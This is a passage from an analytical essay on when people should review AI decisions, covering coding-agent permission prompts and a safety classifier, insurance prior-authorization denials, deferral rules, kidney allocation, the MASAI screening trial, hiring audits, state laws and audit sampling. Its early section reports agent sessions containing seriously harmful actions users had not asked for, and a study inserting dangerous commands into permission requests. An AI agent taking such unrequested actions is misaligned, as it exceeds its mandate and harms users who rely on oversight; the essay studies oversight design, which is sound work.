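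AI agents can create the same problem within one person's working day. An agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own, such as editing files and running commands. A developer can make the agent ask a person for permission before each action, but a long task may involve hundreds of actions.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode that works this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, just as a doctor's 98 percent agreement with the insurer's model would be. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code submits before starting a task. They seem willing to disagree when a single decision covers a lot of work.

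Anthropic also paid for a study of whether people notice danger. The 1,053 professional testers used the tool in a practice environment without knowing what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. At 43 seconds each, the insurer's doctors would review 50 requests in about 36 minutes.

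A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it let through. If people behaved the same way in practice, asking them to review everything the classifier passed would catch about one in 20 of its misses.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. It did not publish how often the testers or the classifier refused safe commands during the study. Without those false override rates, readers can't tell whether either kind of review meets the break-even condition.

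Data from ordinary use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have given the agent different work.

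Many users had stopped reviewing anyway. Sixty-two percent had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. If a rule had required those users to approve every action, their settings would still have let the agent act without approval.

Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started with the classifier deciding which actions to allow. Control returns to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

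### Whether full review is unrealistic

Cigna's denials and Anthropic's tests fit a general argument against reviewing every decision. The argument is that AI produces more decisions than an organisation's staff can read, that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time for each decision, and that hiring enough reviewers to check every decision carefully would cost more than the errors they prevent. Each claim is true in some settings and doubtful in others.

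Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* gives the example of an insurer whose AI goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the review team does not grow fivefold. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the difficulty of scaling up human review during rapid rollouts as a barrier to monitoring AI in use. Participants in NIST's workshops also mentioned the cost of keeping a human in the loop and the difficulty of hiring qualified people. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, so it is good evidence that practitioners worry about the problem, but it does not measure how many cases a person can review.

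The claim about volume is strongest where AI creates the decisions. A coding agent generates its own permission requests, and Cigna used PxDx to deny claims that it had previously paid without review. The hypothetical insurer's 10,000 requests, however, come from doctors, who would send them whether or not it had a model. Before the insurer bought one, its staff had to read every request, which took 278 people at ten minutes per request. If only 20 are left, it is because the insurer chose to cut the department.

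An organisation that can't hire more reviewers could take longer over its decisions. This works for a coding agent, which can wait until its user has read a plan properly. It also does little harm when an insurer is settling a bill for past treatment, although the provider waits longer for the money. It works badly for requests to approve care in advance. Twenty doctors giving ten minutes to each file complete 720 a day, so the backlog grows by 9,280 a day. After 20 working days, 185,600 patients would be waiting, and the doctors would need more than a year of working days to clear the backlog even if no new requests arrived. Delay helps with a temporary surge, but when requests always exceed what the doctors can review, the insurer has to reduce the number of decisions, for example by no longer requiring approval for treatments it almost never refuses.

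Review quality plausibly falls as reviewers get less time per case, but the evidence here is indirect. Anthropic's testers got worse as a session went on, which shows the effect of repetition more than the effect of time per case. AI could also shorten the ten-minute review by preparing the file. If a program found the relevant pages and cut a careful review to three minutes, the insurer would need 84 reviewers instead of 278.

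Those reviewers would still have to catch at least 49 percent of the model's errors to remove as many mistakes as they add. A good index might let them, since a link to the page that contradicts the recommendation lets the doctor refute it in seconds. But a model that missed that page the first time may miss it again when it prepares the file. The insurer could reduce this risk by having a separate program look only for evidence against the recommendation, though both programs might still miss the same evidence. The insurer should time and test the shorter review before it cuts the department, because a three-minute review that caught 40 percent of errors would add more mistakes than it removed.

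Suppose a doctor costs the insurer $1,000 a day. The 278 doctors would then cost $278,000 a day and reduce the day's errors by 62, or about $4,500 per error avoided. With prepared files and the same accuracy, 84 doctors would bring this down to about $1,350. Either amount may be worth paying to prevent the wrong denial of an operation, but neither is worth paying for a $350 blood test unless a missed diagnosis would follow. With the better model, even careful review adds errors, so it would be worth paying for only if it prevented the more harmful kind of error.

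Defenders of full review answer that the savings from AI could pay for the reviewers. The insurer was already paying 278 doctors before it had a model. If those doctors, working alone, got 5 percent of requests wrong, they made 500 errors a day. If the insurer kept all of them and added the model, it would make 138 errors a day and pay about the same as before, plus the cost of the model. An insurer in this position can therefore afford full review, but it won't save anything on the doctors' salaries.

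It is harder to compare review with the model alone, which makes 200 errors and needs no reviewers. An insurer that looked only at its own accounts would count the doctors' salaries in full but might not count the harm from a wrong denial, since the patient bears most of it. A regulator or a court would count both. But even a regulator might prefer to spend $278,000 a day on something that prevented more than 62 errors, such as better medical records or a faster appeal process.

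Twenty doctors could review 720 requests carefully and leave the other 9,280 to the model. If the insurer chose the 720 at random, they would contain about 14 errors, and the day's total would fall from 200 to about 196. That is better than the 258 errors that would result if the doctors hurried through all 10,000, but the reduction from 200 is small because most of the files they review contain no mistake.

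## Sending only some decisions to a person

In selective review, the insurer chooses the 720 files its 20 doctors can review each day, and the model's other 9,280 decisions take effect without review. The doctors would prevent more mistakes if those files contained more of the model's errors. Suppose they contained half of its 200 daily errors. Doctors who caught 80 percent of the errors in those files and wrongly overrode 1 percent of the correct decisions would correct 80 errors and add about 6. That would leave about 126 errors, fewer than the 138 that remain when 278 doctors carefully review every file.

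The 20 doctors never see the other 100 errors, but they can wrongly change only 620 correct decisions, compared with 9,800 under full review. Errors also make up 14 percent of their files instead of 2 percent, and people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. The benefit depends on how well the insurer picks the files they review.

| Share of all errors in the 720 files | Errors in those files | Errors after review |
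|---|---|---|
| 7% (files chosen at random) | 14 | 196 |
| 10% | 20 | 191 |
| 25% | 50 | 167 |
| 43% | 86 | 138 |
| 50% | 100 | 126 |
| 75% | 150 | 86 |

With these reviewers, 20 doctors do as well as 278 once the chosen files contain about 43 percent of the errors.

### When a case is worth a person's time

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) sets out the simplest routing rule, which sends a case to a person when the person is more likely than the model to get it right. This rule leaves out the cost of the person's time and treats all mistakes as equally bad. A fuller rule sends a case to a person when the expected loss that review would avoid is greater than the cost of the review plus the expected loss from the person wrongly overriding the model.

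Let r be the probability that the model's decision on this case is wrong, and k the cost of a review. As before, c is the catch rate and f the false override rate. L is the loss if a wrong decision stands, and M is the loss if the reviewer overturns a correct one. The case should go to a person if

r × c × L > k + (1 − r) × f × M.

A doctor who costs $1,000 a day and reviews 36 files costs about $28 per file. Suppose a wrong denial does $8,000 of harm and a wrong approval $2,000. If the model recommends a denial, L is $8,000 and M is $2,000, and review is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds about 0.7 percent. If the model recommends an approval, the two losses swap and the threshold rises to about 6.4 percent. An average request, with a 2 percent chance of error, should therefore go to a doctor if the model recommends denial and skip review if it recommends approval.

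When less money is at stake, an error must be more likely for review to be worthwhile. If either mistake over a $350 blood test costs $350, review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 11 percent.

If more files pass the test than the doctors can read, the insurer should rank them by expected saving, which is the left side of the inequality minus the right, and send the top 720 to the doctors. A recommended denial with a 5 percent chance of being wrong has an expected saving of about $270, so it ranks above a recommended approval with a 20 percent chance of being wrong, which has one of about $230. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove for a similar rule that this ranking gives the lowest total cost, and that each extra review saves no more than the one before it.

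They also show that sending a set of cases to a person raises overall accuracy only if the person is more accurate on those cases than the model is. The insurer's model is right 98 percent of the time overall but only 86 percent of the time on the 720 chosen files. A doctor who is right 95 percent of the time is less accurate than the model overall but would do better on these files if the doctor's accuracy stayed the same. It may not, because files that confuse the model may confuse the doctor too, so the insurer should measure its doctors' accuracy on the files it actually sends them.

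The cost of a review also depends on how many files are already waiting, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) takes into account. If the insurer sent 1,000 files a day to doctors who could finish 720, the backlog would grow by 280 a day. After 13 working days, a new file would wait more than five days, California's limit for ordinary requests for care. The insurer would have to raise its threshold for review as the queue lengthened, or hire more doctors.

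A system could also ask a person to review only part of a decision. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and strength of evidence. A language model scored all ten, and the researchers examined which also needed a human opinion. Predictions of the paper's final score were almost as accurate with human opinions on three aspects as with human opinions on all ten. Human opinions were most useful on aspects where they varied in ways the model's scores did not follow and where that variation affected the final score. A model that was consistently too generous mattered little, because a simple correction could remove the bias.

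That study used a language model to extract human opinions from up to 3,408 old sets of reviews instead of asking reviewers questions, which probably made the predictions look better than they would in use. Still, an insurer could try the same approach. If a doctor needed two minutes to check whether a file recorded any physiotherapy, 20 doctors could check 3,600 files a day instead of reviewing 720, but they would miss any mistake that the question did not cover.

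### Finding the doubtful cases

The routing rule needs an estimate of r for every case, and the easiest source is the model's own score. A request with a score of 0.51 is more doubtful than one with a score of 0.99. Yu and colleagues compared this kind of confidence rule with one that combined six warning signs, including disagreement between models and distance from past cases. Their model predicted whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon on a given day. They treated missing a warm day as 100 times as bad as doing a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad.

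The elaborate method was slightly better at ranking the model's errors, but it cost more overall, at 0.567 units a day against 0.416 for the plain confidence rule, where one unit is the price of a review. It sent 44 percent of days to an expert, compared with 31 percent for the confidence rule. Because a missed warm day cost so much, the method had to judge whether a risk was above or below 1 percent, and it had learned from only 1,195 days. An insurer could therefore start with the model's own score, provided it had checked that about 80 percent of requests with a score of 0.8 deserved approval.

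*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) reports an October study of kidneys from deceased donors that used a stricter test of doubt. In the United States, an organ procurement organisation offers each kidney to patients in a ranked order. Kidneys deteriorate during the search, and nearly 30 percent of those recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisation can place a kidney faster by going outside the order, but that is unfair to the patients it skips.

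The researchers' models estimated the probability p that someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set the loss from keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order at 1, and the loss from needlessly skipping patients at 0.5. The expected loss is then 1 − p for keeping the normal order and 0.5 × p for skipping patients, so the kidney should stay in the normal order when p is at least two thirds.

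Each estimate came with a 99 percent confidence interval, based on what had happened to other kidneys that matched the same rule. If the whole interval was above two thirds, the kidney stayed in the normal order. If the whole interval was below two thirds, the system recommended going outside that order. An interval of 0.49 to 0.71 includes two thirds, so the system made no decision. This test sends a kidney for review only if the uncertainty could change what should happen to it.

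The system combined two sets of readable rules. It acted if they agreed or if only one of them reached a decision, and it deferred if neither did or if they contradicted each other. It used these rules to resolve 93.5 percent of the 21,574 test kidneys and deferred the other 6.5 percent. The last column below follows from the published accuracy figures.

| Result for the kidney | Share of kidneys | Decisions that matched the historical outcome | Share of all errors |
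|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of rules agreed | 79.4% | 85% | About 60% |
| Only one set reached a decision | 14.2% | 58% | About 30% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | 70% | About 10% |

The study was a retrospective simulation in which XGBoost, a second, more complex model, decided the deferred cases in place of a human. It shows how the cases would have been divided, but not whether a transplant specialist would have decided the deferred ones well. XGBoost was also slightly more accurate than the combined system when it decided every case, 81.5 percent against 80.2 percent. Pollack and colleagues accept the lower accuracy to have rules that people can read.

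Only about a tenth of the errors were among the deferred kidneys. If the insurer's 720 files also contained no more than a tenth of its errors, its total would fall only from 200 errors to 191. The kidneys that most needed a second opinion were those on which only one set of rules reached a decision, but the system decided those without review. If the system had deferred them too, people would have reviewed about 40 percent of the errors, but they would have had to review a fifth of all kidneys.

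Many of the remaining errors occur because a confidence interval measures uncertainty about the rate for a group, not about each case. An interval of 0.92 to 0.94 makes it nearly certain that about 93 of 100 similar kidneys will be matched with a patient early, but it doesn't show which seven won't. A person could identify those seven only by using facts that the rules left out.

Readable rules, however, allow an auditor to check 113 rules instead of the 21,574 organs they were applied to. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the rules with medical literature it had selected. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned kidneys with acute injury, which had been treated as hard to place in past decisions, although recent studies suggest that many of them work well after transplant. Correcting a rule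 changes every case it covers, including cases that look certain. The audit was exploratory, and clinicians would still have to confirm its advice. This kind of audit also requires a model that people can express as a short list of rules, and many of the best models can't be expressed that way.

### Breast scans with one reader or two

The best evidence that selective review works in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that standard arrangement or one in which an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

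*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of scans went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings per 100 scans instead of 200, which matches the 44 percent fall in reading work reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Fewer readings might have led to more missed cancers, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between a normal scan and the next scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

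| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore met its target of showing that the new arrangement was no more than 20 percent worse, but it did not show that interval cancers became rarer. The increase in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

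MASAI is better evidence for cutting a second review of low-risk cases than for cutting the only review, because a radiologist still read every scan. The marks on the scans may also have helped radiologists find cancers, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of choosing one reader or two. An insurer that used two doctors per denial could copy the arrangement quite closely, but one that let its model decide 9,280 requests alone would be going well beyond what MASAI tested.

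### Ranking rejections in hiring

An organisation can also rank decisions by the chance of a particular kind of harm. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) proposes a way to find applicants whom a scoring system rejected because of their sex, race or age. The method scores each person twice, first with their real details and then with the protected details set to those of the favoured group. An applicant counts as harmed if the first score leads to a rejection and the second would not. One woman in the test data scored 28.1 with her real details and 66.3 with the changed ones.

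Barach ranked decisions by the size of the difference between the two scores. Reviewing the top 5 percent found 55 percent of the harmed people, while reviewing a random 5 percent found about 6 percent. The top 5 percent was 733 of 14,653 decisions, close to the number the insurer's 20 doctors could review in a day. But finding 80 percent of the harmed people required reviewing 34 percent of all decisions, and finding 90 percent required 54 percent.

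The data came from a census and contained no job applications. Barach trained a model to predict which people earned more than $50,000 and treated that prediction as the decision to advance a candidate, so the figures may not apply to a real employer. The ranking also seems unnecessary for the harm Barach defines. The two scores are already enough to identify every harmed person, and their cases made up only 0.9 percent of decisions, so a reviewer could check those cases directly.

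Bias that the two scores miss is a harder problem. Education and working hours also differ between groups, but the method leaves them unchanged. When Barach reversed every decision that the protected details had altered, women's selection rate rose from 8 percent of men's to 45 percent. Under the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination, women's rate should be at least 80 percent of men's. An employer that reviewed only the flagged rejections would never look at the cases behind the remaining gap.

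### Automatic approvals and reviewed denials

If the insurer lets the model approve requests alone and sends every recommended denial to a doctor, it does not need a risk score. Suppose the model recommends denying 1,000 requests a day, and 150 of its 200 errors are wrong denials. Reviewing all 1,000 takes 28 doctors, who correct 120 wrong denials and wrongly approve about 9 requests, leaving 89 errors. This leaves fewer errors than careful review of all 10,000 requests and costs about $250 per error avoided instead of $4,500. Even 720 denials picked at random would contain about 108 of the 200 errors, so the earlier assumption that 720 files could contain half the errors is reasonable for an insurer like this one.

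American states are writing this arrangement into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) provides that an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting provider's recommendation. Staff without a clinical licence can still approve requests. The insurer must also review the tool's performance periodically.

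Since the end of June 2026, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The bill does not mention AI, but signing 50 denials at a time, as Cigna's doctors did, would be hard to reconcile with its wording.

RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven more states that passed laws this year. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) gives more detail on four of them.

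| State | In force from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | Only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and insurers report the share of denials that AI aided |
| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | AI must take account of the patient's own history, and insurers certify each year that they monitor its accuracy |
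| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | A qualified professional reviews a medical-necessity denial before it goes out, and insurers audit the tool's accuracy |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | AI may take part in decisions, but a denial needs a clinician's review |
| Utah | January 1, 2027 | The reviewer uses independent judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation |
| Illinois | January 1, 2028 | A person reviews any decision to replace a billing code with a cheaper one |

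Colorado's insurance law is separate from the act on automated decisions that takes effect on the same day. Maryland and Indiana passed related laws this year. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that Maryland's insurers must report their denials every quarter and state whether they used AI, and that the insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise in denials. Indiana bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for changing a claim to a lower-paying code.

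Many patients fall outside these laws. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that most Americans insured through work are in plans their employers fund themselves, which federal law exempts from most state insurance rules. A separate federal rule requires a health professional to review medical-necessity denials in Medicare Advantage, the private form of the public scheme for older people. Many insurers also promised in 2025 to have clinicians review such denials for care that needs advance approval. The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws, which could remove some of these protections.

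Meanwhile, Georgetown CHIR's *Prior Authorization Reform Heats Up* reports that insurers have committed to approving most requests in real time. The Los Angeles Times' *California Law Targets Prior Authorization for 90%-Approved Care* explains that California regulators will list services that health plans approve at least 90 percent of the time, and plans must stop requiring advance approval for them by January 1, 2028. Regulators can leave a service off the list because of fraud or overuse. Health plans opposed the law, arguing that advance approval protects patients from unnecessary procedures.

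That argument applies to automatic approvals too. Requiring review only for denials makes sense if wrong denials do more harm than wrong approvals, which is usually true for the patient. But an unnecessary operation can injure someone, and a doctor who reviews only denials will never catch one. The laws also give insurers a reason to approve small requests, because a denial now requires a review.

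Doctors who review only recommended denials also know what the model recommended, which encourages them to agree with it. If the insurer raised the model's approval threshold so that recommended denials tripled to 3,000 a day, it would need 83 doctors. If it kept 28, each would have about three minutes per file. Arizona's law sets no minimum time for a review. Adding some recommended approvals to the doctors' files would hide the model's recommendation and show how many approvals were wrong, but the doctors would have less time for denials.

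### Confident errors and drift

Every method that relies on the model's confidence misses errors the model makes with high confidence. Suppose the software that reads medical files misses page 40, which records three months of physiotherapy. The model then scores the request as if the patient had never tried physiotherapy. The remaining facts look clear, so the score is far from the threshold and no doctor reviews the file.

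Breast screening has a similar problem. *Performance across different versions* found that, in Norwegian data, the version of the screening software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 percent of the cancers radiologists found at screening, but to only 45 percent of interval cancers.

More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have gone to a single reader. Some may not have been visible yet, but a second reader would have had no chance to find those that were. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a software update raised the share of screening-detected cancers given the top score to 93.5 percent but left that share almost unchanged for interval cancers. Doctors who use such a system should recheck its routing after every update, because a new version can change which patients get two readers.

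Selective review also distorts what the insurer learns, because its doctors judge only the files they receive. If the insurer retrains the model on those judgments, the model improves on requests that already looked doubtful but not on mistakes it made with high confidence. To find those mistakes, the insurer would need to check a random sample of the unreviewed decisions.

Confidence scores also become unreliable under drift. A score of 0.99 is trustworthy only because past requests with that score nearly always deserved approval, and new kinds of request may not follow that pattern. Yu and colleagues tried to guard against this by measuring how far each case was from the model's training data. If a case was too far away, their system set its estimated chance of error to at least one half, which normally sent it to a person.

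They then applied the model to ten other river stations. The safeguard flagged every case, so the system sent them all for review. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers were perfect and unlimited in number, and the insurer's are neither. If a new drug brought in 1,500 unfamiliar requests a day, the safeguard would send all of them to doctors who could read only 720 a day, and its distance measure would not necessarily show which ones to read first.

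The safeguard fails entirely if the right answers change while the requests look the same. Suppose the insurer's policy starts to cover an operation that it used to exclude, and nobody updates the model. The requests resemble the previous year's, so the model keeps denying them with the same high confidence. If this adds 100 wrong denials a day and the insurer selects files by confidence alone, the doctors still correct about 80 errors in their 720 files, and the errors left after review rise from 126 to 226 a day.

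## How a periodic audit measures and finds errors

In a periodic audit, auditors read a random sample of files, so they can find the high-confidence mistakes that selective review misses. A few thousand files are enough to measure how often the system is wrong, but they contain only a tiny share of its errors. The insurer has to use those few errors to find the rest.

### Deciding what counts as an error

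An audit tests a claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which covers audits of whether AI systems keep working when conditions change, proposes that each claim name the system, its expected behaviour, the conditions and the acceptable result. The insurer might claim that its model decided no more than 2.5 percent of requests wrongly between July and September. If the insurer writes down this limit before the audit, its managers can't decide afterwards that whatever error rate the auditors found was good enough.

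"Wrongly" needs a definition too. Suppose a surgeon forgets to attach the record of a patient's physiotherapy and the model denies the operation. The denial is correct given the file but wrong given the patient's actual treatment. Auditors who check only the file measure the model's errors. Phoning the surgeon as well costs more, but it lets them measure errors in the whole process, including the request form. The insurer should also count wrong denials and wrong approvals separately, because they do different amounts of harm.

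### Choosing the reference standard

Later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, are often missing for the people a system rejects, as they were for the detained defendants in the bail studies. This limits their use as a reference standard, even though they seem the most objective one. An employer never sees rejected candidates at work, so an audit that followed only the people it hired could find bad hires but not wrong rejections.

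Organisations can fill part of this gap by overriding the model in a few randomly chosen cases. A bank could lend to 50 of every 1,000 applicants its model would reject. If 40 of them repaid, the bank would estimate that 80 percent of the rejected group would have repaid, give or take 11 points. The estimate would cost it 10 bad loans. An employer could interview a few randomly chosen people whom the software had screened out. This works less well for the insurer, because a patient who recovers without an operation may still have needed it. The insurer's best standard is the judgement of specialists who read the whole file.

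The specialists should not see the model's answer, which could sway them as the supposed AI swayed the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. If seeing the answer led the insurer's panel to accept half of the model's mistakes, a true error rate of 2 percent would appear as 1 percent. Before the file goes to the panel, staff have to remove the recommendation, the letter to the patient and any summary the model wrote.

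Even when the model's answer is hidden from the panel, the panel still makes its own mistakes, which matter a great deal when the model is rarely wrong. When a doctor who is less accurate than the model disagrees with it, the doctor is usually wrong. The table assumes that each doctor is wrong on 5 percent of files, independently of the model and the other doctors, and that the model's true error rate is 2 percent.

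| Who judges each file | Error rate the audit reports | Readings needed for 3,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 6.8% | 3,000 |
| Three doctors, with the majority deciding | 2.7% | 9,000 |
| One doctor, then two more if the first disagrees with the model | 2.4% | About 3,400 |

The last arrangement is the cheapest way to get a reasonable figure. The additional doctors should also receive some files on which the first doctor agreed with the model, or they will guess why they were sent a file. Real doctors share some blind spots, so a panel would do worse than the table suggests. It would make fewer mistakes if it had more time per file than the original reviewers did.

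### Drawing the sample and estimating the rate

The auditors draw the sample at random from a list of every decision in the period, including those that no person saw. Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample, because few patients file them and almost none would object to a wrong approval.

Even a small sample can show that errors are rare. If the error rate were 1 percent, 300 random cases would contain no errors only about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). An audit that finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. If it found one error, that limit would rise to about 1.6 percent. One doctor could read the 300 files in a little over eight days.

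Estimating a rate takes many more cases than showing that it is low. If p is the error rate and n the number of cases, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

To estimate a 2 percent rate to within half a point, the insurer needs about 3,000 cases, which would take 84 reviewer-days at 36 files a day, reading each file once. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point would take four times as many cases. The size of the caseload hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 3,000 files would be enough whether an insurer makes 900,000 decisions a quarter or nine million.

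The insurer can get the same precision from fewer files by sampling denials more heavily. In the earlier example, 150 of the 1,000 daily denials were wrong, compared with 50 of the 9,000 approvals. Auditors could draw about 560 denials and 1,060 approvals, calculate the error rate in each group, and weight the two rates by the groups' true sizes. They would then need about 1,620 files instead of 3,000, and would have enough denials for a useful estimate of the error rate among them.

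Small groups of patients also need separate samples. If people with a rare disease make up 1 percent of applicants, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Finding no errors in 30 files rules out only an error rate above about 10 percent, so the model could be wrong about this group four times as often as about everyone else without the audit revealing it. Measuring a rate of about 2 percent to within one point in this group takes about 750 files. The auditors can draw these separately from the 9,000 requests the group makes in a quarter, then weight the group at its true 1 percent when they calculate the overall rate.

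### The cost of waiting for the next audit

An audit covers a period that has already ended. Owotogbe and colleagues note that evidence from an assessment can go out of date when the incoming data, the model or the conditions of use change. Suppose the insurer audits once a quarter, and a software update raises the error rate from 2 to 5 percent the day after an audit. The model then makes 300 extra errors a day, or 27,000 in the 90 days before the next audit.

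A daily sample of 100 files would reveal the jump in about a week. Seven days of samples contain 700 files, with about 14 errors at the old rate and 35 at the new one. If the insurer investigated whenever a week's sample contained 24 or more errors, it would raise a false alarm in fewer than one week in 100 and catch the jump in its first week about 98 percent of the time.

| Schedule | Reviewer-days per quarter | Time to notice the jump | Extra errors by then |
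|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 files at the end of the quarter | 84 | 90 days | 27,000 |
| 33 files a day | About 84 | About three weeks | 6,300 |
| 100 files a day | 250 | About a week | 2,100 |

Spreading the quarterly sample over the quarter costs nothing extra and prevents three quarters of the additional errors. The insurer can still add up the daily results to get its quarterly estimate. But preventing those errors depends on prompt verdicts. A lender that waits a year to see whether borrowers repay will learn of a jump in errors a year late, even if it samples every day.

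### Tracing causes and reopening cases

A quarterly sample of 3,000 files would contain about 60 errors, and the other decisions made that quarter would contain almost 18,000 more. Correcting only the 60 would help very few patients, so the auditors have to find out why each error happened and look for other cases with the same cause.

Suppose 24 of the 60 errors occurred because the software had skipped pages in scanned records. The insurer can then estimate that this fault caused about 7,200 errors over the quarter, with a range of roughly 4,300 to 10,100. It can search its database for every request in which the software processed fewer pages than the file contained, run those requests through the repaired system, and send the ones with a changed result to a doctor. Some patients will have paid for the treatment themselves or gone without it, so the insurer also has to write to them and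 offer repayment or a new decision.

Sampling is bad at finding rare faults. A fault that causes one wrong denial a day affects 90 patients a quarter, but a sample of 3,000 has only about a one in four chance of including any of them. Appeals and complaints remain useful for such cases because the patient knows something has gone wrong.

### Quality control in US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), also known as food stamps, helps more than 37 million Americans buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much each household receives. Their audit is older than modern AI and checks payments for errors by either caseworkers or computers.

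*SNAP Quality Control*, a guide from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), describes how states and the department measure errors in SNAP, the food benefit programme that USDA oversees. Each month, every state reviews a sample of households that receive benefits, checking their circumstances against several sources and interviewing their members. USDA staff then review some of the same cases, and the department uses regression, a statistical method, to combine the two sets of findings into an official error rate. States must repay households that received too little and recover money from those that received too much.

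Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, write that reviewers have more time and information per case than the caseworkers who made the original decisions. In fiscal year 2023, reviewers checked the cases of 45,467 of 22.2 million households, or about one in 490. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the reviews cost about $100 million a year.

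The error rate is based on dollars, and it includes a wrong payment only if the mistake is above a tolerance, which was $58 in fiscal year 2026. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in benefits. The state pays $200,000 to households that don't qualify, overpays others by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6 percent, because underpayments add to the total instead of cancelling overpayments.

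FRAC objects that some of the errors are only paperwork mistakes. A reviewer may count a case as wrong because the landlord's form lacks a telephone number, even though the household received the right amount. The state needs to know about missing documents, but an audit that counts them together with wrong payments makes it hard to tell how many families received the wrong amount.

The national error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments (USDA, 2026). Starting in October 2027, a federal law passed in 2025 will require states to pay part of the benefits for the first time, with each state's share depending on its error rate. States can choose their 2025 or 2026 rate for the first year. The table uses the 2025 rates.

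| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | States in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | None for up to two years | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

The samples are too small for such narrow bands. In 2023, federal reviewers examined between 155 cases in Delaware and 428 in Wisconsin, and Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that the typical 95 percent confidence interval was about 4.4 points wide. The middle bands are only 2 points wide. WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) reports that Nebraska avoided the charge with a 2025 rate of 5.9 percent. If its sample was about as precise as the average, its true rate could be from 3.7 to 8.1 percent. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that sampling chance could have determined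 whether California paid nothing or more than $2 billion based on its 2023 figures.

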